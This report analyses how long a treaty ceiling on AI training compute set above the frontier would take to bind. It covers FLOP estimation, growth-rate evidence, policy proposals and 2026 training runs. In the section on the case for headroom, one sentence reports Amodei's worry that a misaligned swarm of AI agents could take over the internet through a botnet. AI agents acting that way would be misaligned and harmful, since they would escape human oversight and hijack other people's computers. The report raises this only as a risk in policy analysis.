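# How many years of headroom a training-compute ceiling above the frontier would provide

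## What a training-compute ceiling limits and how headroom is measured

A training-compute ceiling is a fixed upper limit on the number of calculations used to train any one AI model. Developers run these calculations on specialised chips, and models have generally become more capable as the number has grown. The idea that governments should agree on a maximum goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A ceiling below the largest existing training runs would stop work on runs of that size at once, while one well above them would let developers carry on as before until their runs reached it.

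The compute used in training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. If that pace continues, training runs would reach a ceiling set at 10 times the largest known run in about a year and a half, 100 times in about three years, and 1,000 times in about four to five years. These estimates assume that developers find enough money, chips and electricity for each larger run. Shortages would lengthen them.

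### What the terms mean

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is a rate measured in FLOP per second.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it based on the results. The frontier is the set of the largest runs completed by a given date. The baseline here is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The three ceilings are therefore 5 × 10^27, 5 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

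Any treaty would have to define which computations count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds that there is no agreed standard and that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A ceiling on pretraining alone would be easy to avoid, since a developer could stop pretraining just below it and use its remaining compute for reinforcement learning. Below, "training compute" means the compute used across all stages.

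Headroom is the time between the adoption of a ceiling and the first run that would reach it. With steady growth it follows from two numbers:

headroom in years = log(ceiling ÷ frontier) ÷ log(growth factor)

For a tenfold ceiling and fivefold yearly growth, this gives 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4 years. With fourfold growth, it gives 1.7 years. Because of the logarithm, each further factor of ten adds the same amount of time, so raising the ceiling a hundredfold adds only about three years. For the same reason, errors in the baseline have a fairly small effect. If Grok 4 took twice the estimated compute, every figure would shrink by about five months.

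The starting date matters more. The baseline run dates from July 2025, and if growth has held since then, the frontier in December 2026 is close to ten times higher. A ceiling of 5 × 10^27 FLOP adopted now would then constrain frontier training almost immediately. Negotiators who wanted the full year and a half of headroom would have to set the ceiling as a multiple of the largest run at the time of signing, which requires knowing that run's size.

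### From chips to FLOP

Developers rarely publish their totals. Outsiders can estimate them from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Hardware is usually measured in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. No run achieves this peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. We assume 40% utilisation, meaning that a run achieves 40% of peak speed. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one H100 therefore contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

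Dividing the baseline by that number gives about 160,000 H100s running for 90 days. Training runs at the three ceilings would need about 1.6 million, 16 million and 160 million. These figures are in H100-equivalents. Newer chips each do the work of several H100s, so the physical count would be lower.

The assumptions behind this standard run are conventional, but others are defensible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, compared with about five years on the standard run's assumptions. MIRI's figure fits 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, at 50% utilisation. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.5, equivalent to about seven months of growth at the frontier. Training for longer has a similar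 effect, and a developer willing to train for 180 days needs half the chips.

### Where actual proposals sit

A training-compute ceiling forbids training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Most of the compute figures in existing law are thresholds, which allow developers to train larger models but impose duties such as reporting or safety testing. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends this lighter use, with compute as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Developers routinely cross such thresholds. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

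MIRI's own proposal is a true ceiling, deliberately set too low to leave any headroom. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would cover further training of existing models. The 10^24 limit is 1/500 of Grok 4's estimated training compute. It would rule out even another training run the size of that for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though people could keep using existing models.

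The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a higher ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which calls for hard caps on both the training and the operation of AI systems. Its eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, sets the initial training cap at 10^27 FLOP. A footnote there describes this as more compute than had been used to train any AI system up to then, so the limit had some headroom, but not much, when Aguirre published it in March 2025. Grok 4 came within a factor of two of it four months later, and at fivefold annual growth the frontier would have crossed it around the end of that year.

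Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than is usual. Under the definitions in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the total for a distilled model (a small model that learns from a larger one's outputs) includes the compute that went into the larger model. Compute used for trial models that people examine and discard does not count. An international agency could later lower the cap to offset better algorithms, or raise it if safety guarantees allowed.

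| Limit | FLOP | Multiple of baseline | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Effect above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, lower limit | 10^22 | 1/50,000 | 3 | approval and monitoring |
| MIRI, upper limit | 10^24 | 1/500 | 320 | ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 1/50 | 3,200 | duties |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 1/5 | 32,000 | duties |
| Baseline (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 | 1 | 160,000 | none |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 2 | 320,000 | ban |
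| 10x ceiling | 5 × 10^27 | 10 | 1.6 million | ban |
| 100x ceiling | 5 × 10^28 | 100 | 16 million | ban |
| 1,000x ceiling | 5 × 10^29 | 1,000 | 160 million | ban |

All the bans in the table apply to single models. A developer could still train any number of models just below the limit, spend any amount on research, and run the models for any number of customers. Aguirre adds a second cap, on how fast a system operates, partly to close that gap.

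### Why the question is live in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

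None of this amounts to support for a cap on run size. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* again rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. As Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the legislation outlined in Part 2 would block the training of models whose capabilities outrun their safety and security. It would also impose a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of that wait.

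OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies split words into different numbers of pieces, which distorts simple comparisons of their models' perplexity. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. A FLOP total has neither problem, though it is less informative about what the model can do.

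The most detailed menu comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing for outside customers and for safety work
- a cap on how capable a model may be if companies use it for AI research
- a maximum level of risk, with independent assessors to judge it

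The second has since become a fuller plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. A company under that rule could still use its whole allowance on one giant training run. A training-compute ceiling would prevent that run but wouldn't limit the total compute used for research.

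Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, would class both as input limits, which are easy to measure and agree to but, in Leicht's view, also fairly easy to game. Enforcing either one requires much the same mechanisms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the obvious way around almost any input limit is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so audited accounts of compute use have to come first.

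### The case for headroom and the case against

A high ceiling is attractive mostly for political reasons. Nobody has to cancel a run or write off a data centre on the day of signing, because the ceiling rules out only runs larger than any the parties have yet done. The parties also get time to build the institutions that enforcement would need. Aguirre notes that the EU AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to force. If these institutions took as long, training runs would reach the 10x ceiling far too soon, the 100x ceiling would be tight, and only the 1,000x ceiling would leave a margin. Large runs are also easier to police. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24.

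Headroom is different from delay. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but that extra time comes from slowing development. Under a ceiling with headroom, development runs at full speed until the limit binds, so the agreement gains no time before then. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because, in the meantime, the growing number of chips becomes harder to track and governments may build secret facilities. They add that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, so the later a fixed ceiling binds, the stronger the models it allows.

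Their main objection is that if a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the ceiling allows, limits on training would come too late, and governments would also have to control the use of AI, which is far more intrusive. Nobody knows how much training compute such a model would take. MIRI therefore favors a low limit, while accepting that a limit set too low would forgo a great deal of value. Even Aguirre expects that a compute limit would still allow general AI powerful enough to disrupt society, unless the limit is quite low.

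The case for headroom depends on a guess that the serious dangers lie above the ceiling. That guess looks weaker in late 2026 than it did when these proposals first appeared. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is even roughly right, a year and a half of unrestrained growth is too long.

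## The record of past training runs

Headroom depends on how large the biggest training runs already are and how fast they have been growing. Most of the public evidence on both comes from one database, kept by Epoch AI. It covers more than 3,700 models from the 1950s to the present, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes part of it. Developers rarely publish the total compute used in training, so Epoch usually has to estimate it from indirect evidence. Since early 2025, developers of the leading closed models have released very little of this evidence.

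### How outsiders estimate a run

A training run's total compute is easiest to establish when the developer states it. Epoch AI's list of models trained on at least 10^25 FLOP, which dates from about mid-2025, has 33 entries, but only one, Inflection-2, has a total taken directly from the developer's announcement.

When there is no total, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the database, recommends counting operations where possible. For most language models the count comes to:

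training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case only that fraction counts.

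The next best method is the hardware formula introduced above. OpenAI said that training its 2020 model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Guessing the utilisation adds little error, because large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%. Not knowing the number of chips or the length of the run adds much more. For GPT-4, both figures come from secondhand reports. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would mean that those chips ran at about a third of their peak speed.

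If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models with known training compute, and finds the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. The estimate is the median over all available benchmarks. Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). The largest error shown was for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient Chinese model whose compute the method overestimated by a factor of 4.6.

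That miss points to a bias toward overestimating the size of new models, because training methods keep improving and the estimates are based on older models. For this reason Epoch declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excludes reasoning models, which owe some of their performance to extra computation when they answer. Nearly every leading model is now a reasoning model, so the fallback for secretive developers no longer works for the models where it would be most useful.

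Epoch AI labels its training-compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and expects the true value to be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, 90% of the time. At fivefold yearly growth, those factors correspond to about 8, 17 and 26 months of headroom.

Epoch also makes no adjustment for number format, so a developer can roughly double its total on the same chips by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. It is also unclear whether the totals include fine-tuning. The methods page assigns it a separate column, but the field description that Our World in Data reproduces defines the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The difference was negligible when training after pretraining took about 1% of the compute, but reinforcement learning can now take a large share.

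### How fast the largest runs have grown

The four- to fivefold annual growth rate used throughout the debate on ceilings comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study, which fitted exponential trends to models released between 2010 and May 2024. The study had three times as many compute estimates as Epoch's previous analysis, from 2022. A model is "notable" if it was highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, was historically important or had many users, and "top 10" if it was among the ten largest when it was released.

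| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | from 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Top 10, with the AlphaGo models | from 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
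| Top 10 language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest | from August 2017 | 5x | 3x to 10x |
| Google DeepMind's largest | from July 2012 | 5x | 4x to 6x |
| Meta's largest | from July 2015 | 7x | 5x to 10x |

The 9.5x for language models as a whole is the outlier. Epoch attributes it to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field. Once the largest ones had caught up, around the time of GPT-3 in 2020, their growth fell to about 5x.

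Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. Epoch suggests, without much confidence, that early researchers ran experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which had to be built first. If that's right, growth since 2018 has depended on construction and budgets, and is a better guide to the future than the faster growth before it.

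How much the growth in training compute slowed depends on whether two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are counted. Their training runs were so large for their time that including them makes growth in the following years look slower. Epoch left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. That choice was reasonable in 2024 but is a bit harder to justify now, because reinforcement learning for language models also uses much of its compute to generate attempts.

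To check its growth rates, Epoch projected forward from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020). Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10^25 at the release of Google's Gemini Ultra nine months later. Growth of 5x a year gives 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch's estimates for the actual models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall between the two projections. Both models were in the data that produced the growth rates, which weakens the test. From pre-GPT-3 data alone, Epoch would have projected growth of anywhere from 3x to 7x a year.

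Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, gives the same rate and a total increase of about 10,000-fold in the trend among the five largest models.

Errors in single estimates affect a growth rate less than they affect a baseline. If Epoch's figures were accurate in 2020 but had drifted to three times too high by 2026, true growth would be about 4.2x a year instead of 5x. But an interval from a statistical fit reflects the scatter of the models in the database, so it doesn't account for large runs missing from the database.

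### The lower estimate of 3.5x

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects growth of about 3.5x a year, possibly much less. One way it gets there is to multiply growth in spending by growth in the computation each dollar buys:

2.6 × 1.35 = 3.5

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar spending figure from a detailed cost model in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Combined with the same gain in performance per dollar, that interval gives compute growth of 2.7x to 4.2x a year.

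Newer inputs remove most of the disagreement. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x a year, which together imply that compute grows 5.2x a year. This 3.5x growth in cost is easy to confuse with the other 3.5x figure, which is growth in compute. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the result depends heavily on the years chosen.

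The agreement between 5.2x and 5x isn't independent confirmation, though, because Epoch often calculates a model's cost from its chip-hours, which it also uses to estimate compute. If Epoch has overestimated the chip-hours of recent models, both numbers will be too high.

Redwood's figure is also a forecast, while Epoch's describes the past, so both could be right. Redwood argued in May 2025 that only xAI's Grok 3 was clearly on the old trend, and that other companies had kept few models in service that were trained with much more compute than GPT-4. It also expected training runs to stop getting longer, because a long run locks in the methods that were current when it began, which is a bigger disadvantage when methods improve quickly. The last reason for its forecast was that the returns to pretraining seemed to have fallen, while reinforcement learning was harder to scale up, partly for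 lack of suitable tasks.

For a ceiling the gap is moderate. At 3.5x a year, each factor of ten takes 22 months instead of 17.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has also separated the growth in the ten largest models since 2018 into its components:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
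| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about 27% |

These multiply to 3.6x, below the 4.2x that Epoch measures directly for the same period. The difference arises because many models lack data on at least one component. For models with data on all three, the combined trend is 4.3x. Utilisation has also improved, by perhaps 1.1x a year, but Epoch has figures for only 22 models and left it out of the breakdown.

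Developers can buy more chips for as long as money, factories and power stations permit, and chip designers have a fairly steady record of improvement. Run length is more limited, because developers won't train a model for years on end. In a separate analysis of 38 language models, Epoch AI warned that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If nothing else changed, growth of 4.2x would then drop to about 2.7x, but developers may well compensate by buying chips faster. Among the five largest models, the increase in chip numbers accounts for nearly half of the growth.

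### The baseline: Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but it had no disclosed total to work from. It started with what was known about the resources used for Grok 3, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, which comes to $490 million at about $2 per hour. Epoch notes that the estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and that the uncertainty is significant.

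These numbers are rough. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours would produce only about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 5 × 10^26, the chips would have to average about 56% of peak, which is above the normal range, or do part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. Using 3.5 × 10^26 instead would add about two and a half months to the headroom under a fixed ceiling.

The baseline may also be too low. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that, according to xAI, Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, only 4 × 10^25 below the baseline. If pretraining compute stayed the same, a tenfold increase fits within that gap only if reinforcement learning took about 1% of Grok 3's compute. At 5%, Grok 4 would have used about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer mentions claims that xAI had completed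 a run of 10^27 FLOP but calls them dubious, with other estimates closer to 10^26. A factor of two either way seems a fair margin for the baseline.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not follow this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February.

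Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning). New techniques for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. When post-training is 1% of the budget, tripling it raises the total cost by only about 2%. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

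OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But they needed a lot of experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model, and good training tasks were scarce. Competitors were also gaining ground, notably Anthropic in coding, so OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5. Using a smaller model saved compute only on the final run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

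Hardware was also an obstacle. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to take those chips from its customers and researchers for months.

Epoch didn't expect developers to be able to rely on scaling post-training for long. By one estimate, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it again would then take nearly as much compute as tripling both. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

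The sizes of both models are still unclear. Epoch's list has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from benchmarks, but its newsletter puts the model's cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which suggests several times 10^26. Even the illustrative $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. The newsletter seems closer to the truth, because GPT-4.5 was weak for its size and an estimate from benchmarks would therefore be too low.

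The episode matters for ceilings because the largest model was no longer the best one. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute. A ceiling adopted in March 2023 at ten times GPT-4's compute would have blocked Grok 3 and Grok 4 but allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3.

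### What is known about the runs of 2026

The best-documented run of 2026 is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the company's Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying that these were Grace Blackwell chips. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the chips were used for Astra's pretraining, so the compute for reinforcement learning would be additional.

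OpenAI has not disclosed the run's length or total FLOP, but the chip count allows a rough calculation. A Grace Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s.

| Assumptions for 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 30% utilisation, 16-bit | 4 × 10^26 | 0.8 |
| 90 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit (standard run) | 8 × 10^26 | 1.6 |
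| 180 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3 |
| 90 days, 40% utilisation, 8-bit | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3 |
| 180 days, 40% utilisation, 8-bit | 3 × 10^27 | 6 |

The middle rows, from 8 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, are the most plausible for pretraining. If they are right, Epoch was probably correct that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers also likely moved a little faster than Josh You expected, since he thought nobody would do another pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. With 100,000 of these chips, on standard assumptions, OpenAI would have reached 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

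Less is known about the other candidates. R&D World reported rumours that xAI was training Grok 5, with 6 trillion parameters, on more than 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus 2 data centre. If those were Blackwell chips, a standard run would use about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, but this estimate is weak because it relies on a leaked specification. Anthropic and Google have not disclosed chip counts or compute totals for Claude Mythos and Gemini 4, and either could be larger than Astra.

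Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but this is weak evidence that nobody has done a larger one, because parts of the summary are out of date. For example, it lists a data centre with the capacity of 700,000 H100s as the largest known, while Epoch's November dashboard includes one more than twice that size. Astra is probably larger than Grok 4, but Grok 4 remains the baseline because there is a worked estimate of its compute.

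### A pause, a continued trend or missing data

Growth in training compute largely paused in 2025. Grok 4 used barely more compute than Grok 3 by Epoch's estimates, and GPT-5 was a step down. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* dates the return of notably larger models to late 2025 and names Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as the likely cases. Its guess is that their designers sized them for 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, or about 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be a big step for Google and Anthropic, but no more than Grok 4 had already used. So there is no good evidence that anyone clearly exceeded Grok 4 in the second half of 2025.

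Astra ended the pause in growth but did not clearly restore the earlier trend. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have brought the largest run to about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, and 4x a year would have brought it to 2.5 × 10^27. Only the table's most generous estimate for Astra comes close. The shortfall looks smaller over a longer period. The largest known run grew 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If Astra used 8 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, extending the period to include it lowers the rate to between 3.5x and 3.9x a year. OpenAI's growth from GPT-4 to Astra was slower, at 2.8x to 3.5x a year.

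These rates are closer to Redwood's estimate than to Epoch's, but they are probably too low for the frontier as a whole. They leave out Astra's reinforcement learning and are based on the assumption that no other company trained anything larger. The record since early 2025 is too incomplete to rule out a larger run. On Epoch AI's list, eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, among them o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every closed model on the list released after February 2025 has either no figure or one that Epoch marks as speculative, so a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP at Google could have gone unnoticed.

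Some of the delay was deliberate. OpenAI's safety rules require it to halt development when a model reaches a critical level of dangerous capability, and Astra was its first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity. Last Week in AI reports that OpenAI then put its largest planned frontier run on hold. Hardware doesn't seem to have been the reason, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. If those are also Grace Blackwell chips, a standard run on all of them would reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

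The largest runs most likely grew little between early 2025 and early 2026 and then started growing again. The public record is too thin to establish the new rate precisely, but a range of 3.5x to 5x a year covers most of the evidence. The starting point is just as uncertain for anyone negotiating now. The 10x ceiling, measured from Grok 4, is only about three to six times Astra's probable pretraining compute.

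## When each ceiling would be reached if growth continued

Suppose the largest run so far took C FLOP and frontier training compute multiplies by g every year. After t years the largest run takes C × g^t FLOP, and it reaches a ceiling of L when

C × g^t = L

Dividing by C and taking logarithms gives the formula for headroom used above:

t = log(L ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

With base-10 logarithms, the numerator is 1, 2 or 3 for ceilings of 10, 100 or 1,000 times the frontier. The denominator is yearly growth in orders of magnitude.

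| Growth per year | 10x ceiling (years) | 100x ceiling (years) | 1,000x ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 5x | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 4x | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 3.5x | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 2.5x | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 2x | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 1.5x | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 |

The record of past runs supports growth rates of 3.5x to 5x. The 2.5x row matches Epoch AI's estimate of the current growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The bottom row is roughly the growth developers would get if they stopped raising their budgets, since each dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before.

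### Errors in the growth rate

Each further factor of ten adds the same number of years, so a mistake about growth shifts the date three times as far for the 1,000x ceiling as for the 10x ceiling. If growth is fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the 10x ceiling is reached about three months later and the 1,000x ceiling about eight months later. If growth falls to 2.5x, the delays are 13 months and more than three years. Underestimating growth by the same amount has a smaller effect, since sixfold growth would bring the 1,000x date forward by only five months.

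The growth rate may also change before a ceiling is reached. Suppose that one year after a ceiling takes effect, growth drops from 4.2x to 2.7x a year because training runs stop getting longer, a slowdown Epoch AI has warned about. The 10x ceiling would last only 1.9 years instead of 1.6, because the first year of faster growth would already have used up most of the headroom. The 100x ceiling would last 4.2 years instead of 3.2, and the 1,000x ceiling 6.5 instead of 4.8. A slowdown that begins in a few years would therefore add very little time before a low ceiling is reached, but much more for a high one.

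### Errors in the baseline

At a given growth rate, an error in the baseline moves all three dates by the same amount. In years, that shift is the logarithm of the error factor divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. A twofold error moves the dates by about five months if compute grows 5x a year, nine months at 2.5x, and more than a year and a half at 1.5x.

The bigger problem is the baseline's age, since fivefold annual growth from July 2025 would already have used up the 10x ceiling's headroom. There is no public evidence of a run that large, but outsiders could easily have missed one. The next table keeps the same three ceilings but starts the fivefold annual growth in December 2026.

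| Largest run as of December 2026 | FLOP | 10x ceiling (years) | 100x ceiling (years) | 1,000x ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing larger than Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, lower estimate | 8 × 10^26 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, higher estimate | 1.6 × 10^27 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Fivefold growth since Grok 4 | 5 × 10^27 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

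The top and bottom rows differ by 1.4 years in every column, which is all of the headroom under the 10x ceiling and a third of the headroom under the 1,000x ceiling.

On December 4, 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this total includes reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

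A run of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth of the baseline, or one year behind it at fivefold annual growth, so a developer at that level would reach the three ceilings in about 2.4, 3.9 and 5.3 years. But headroom ends when the first developer reaches the ceiling, so it depends on the largest run anywhere. Anthropic's word "most" also allows for the possibility that some of its own runs were larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers the statement consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, three times the baseline.

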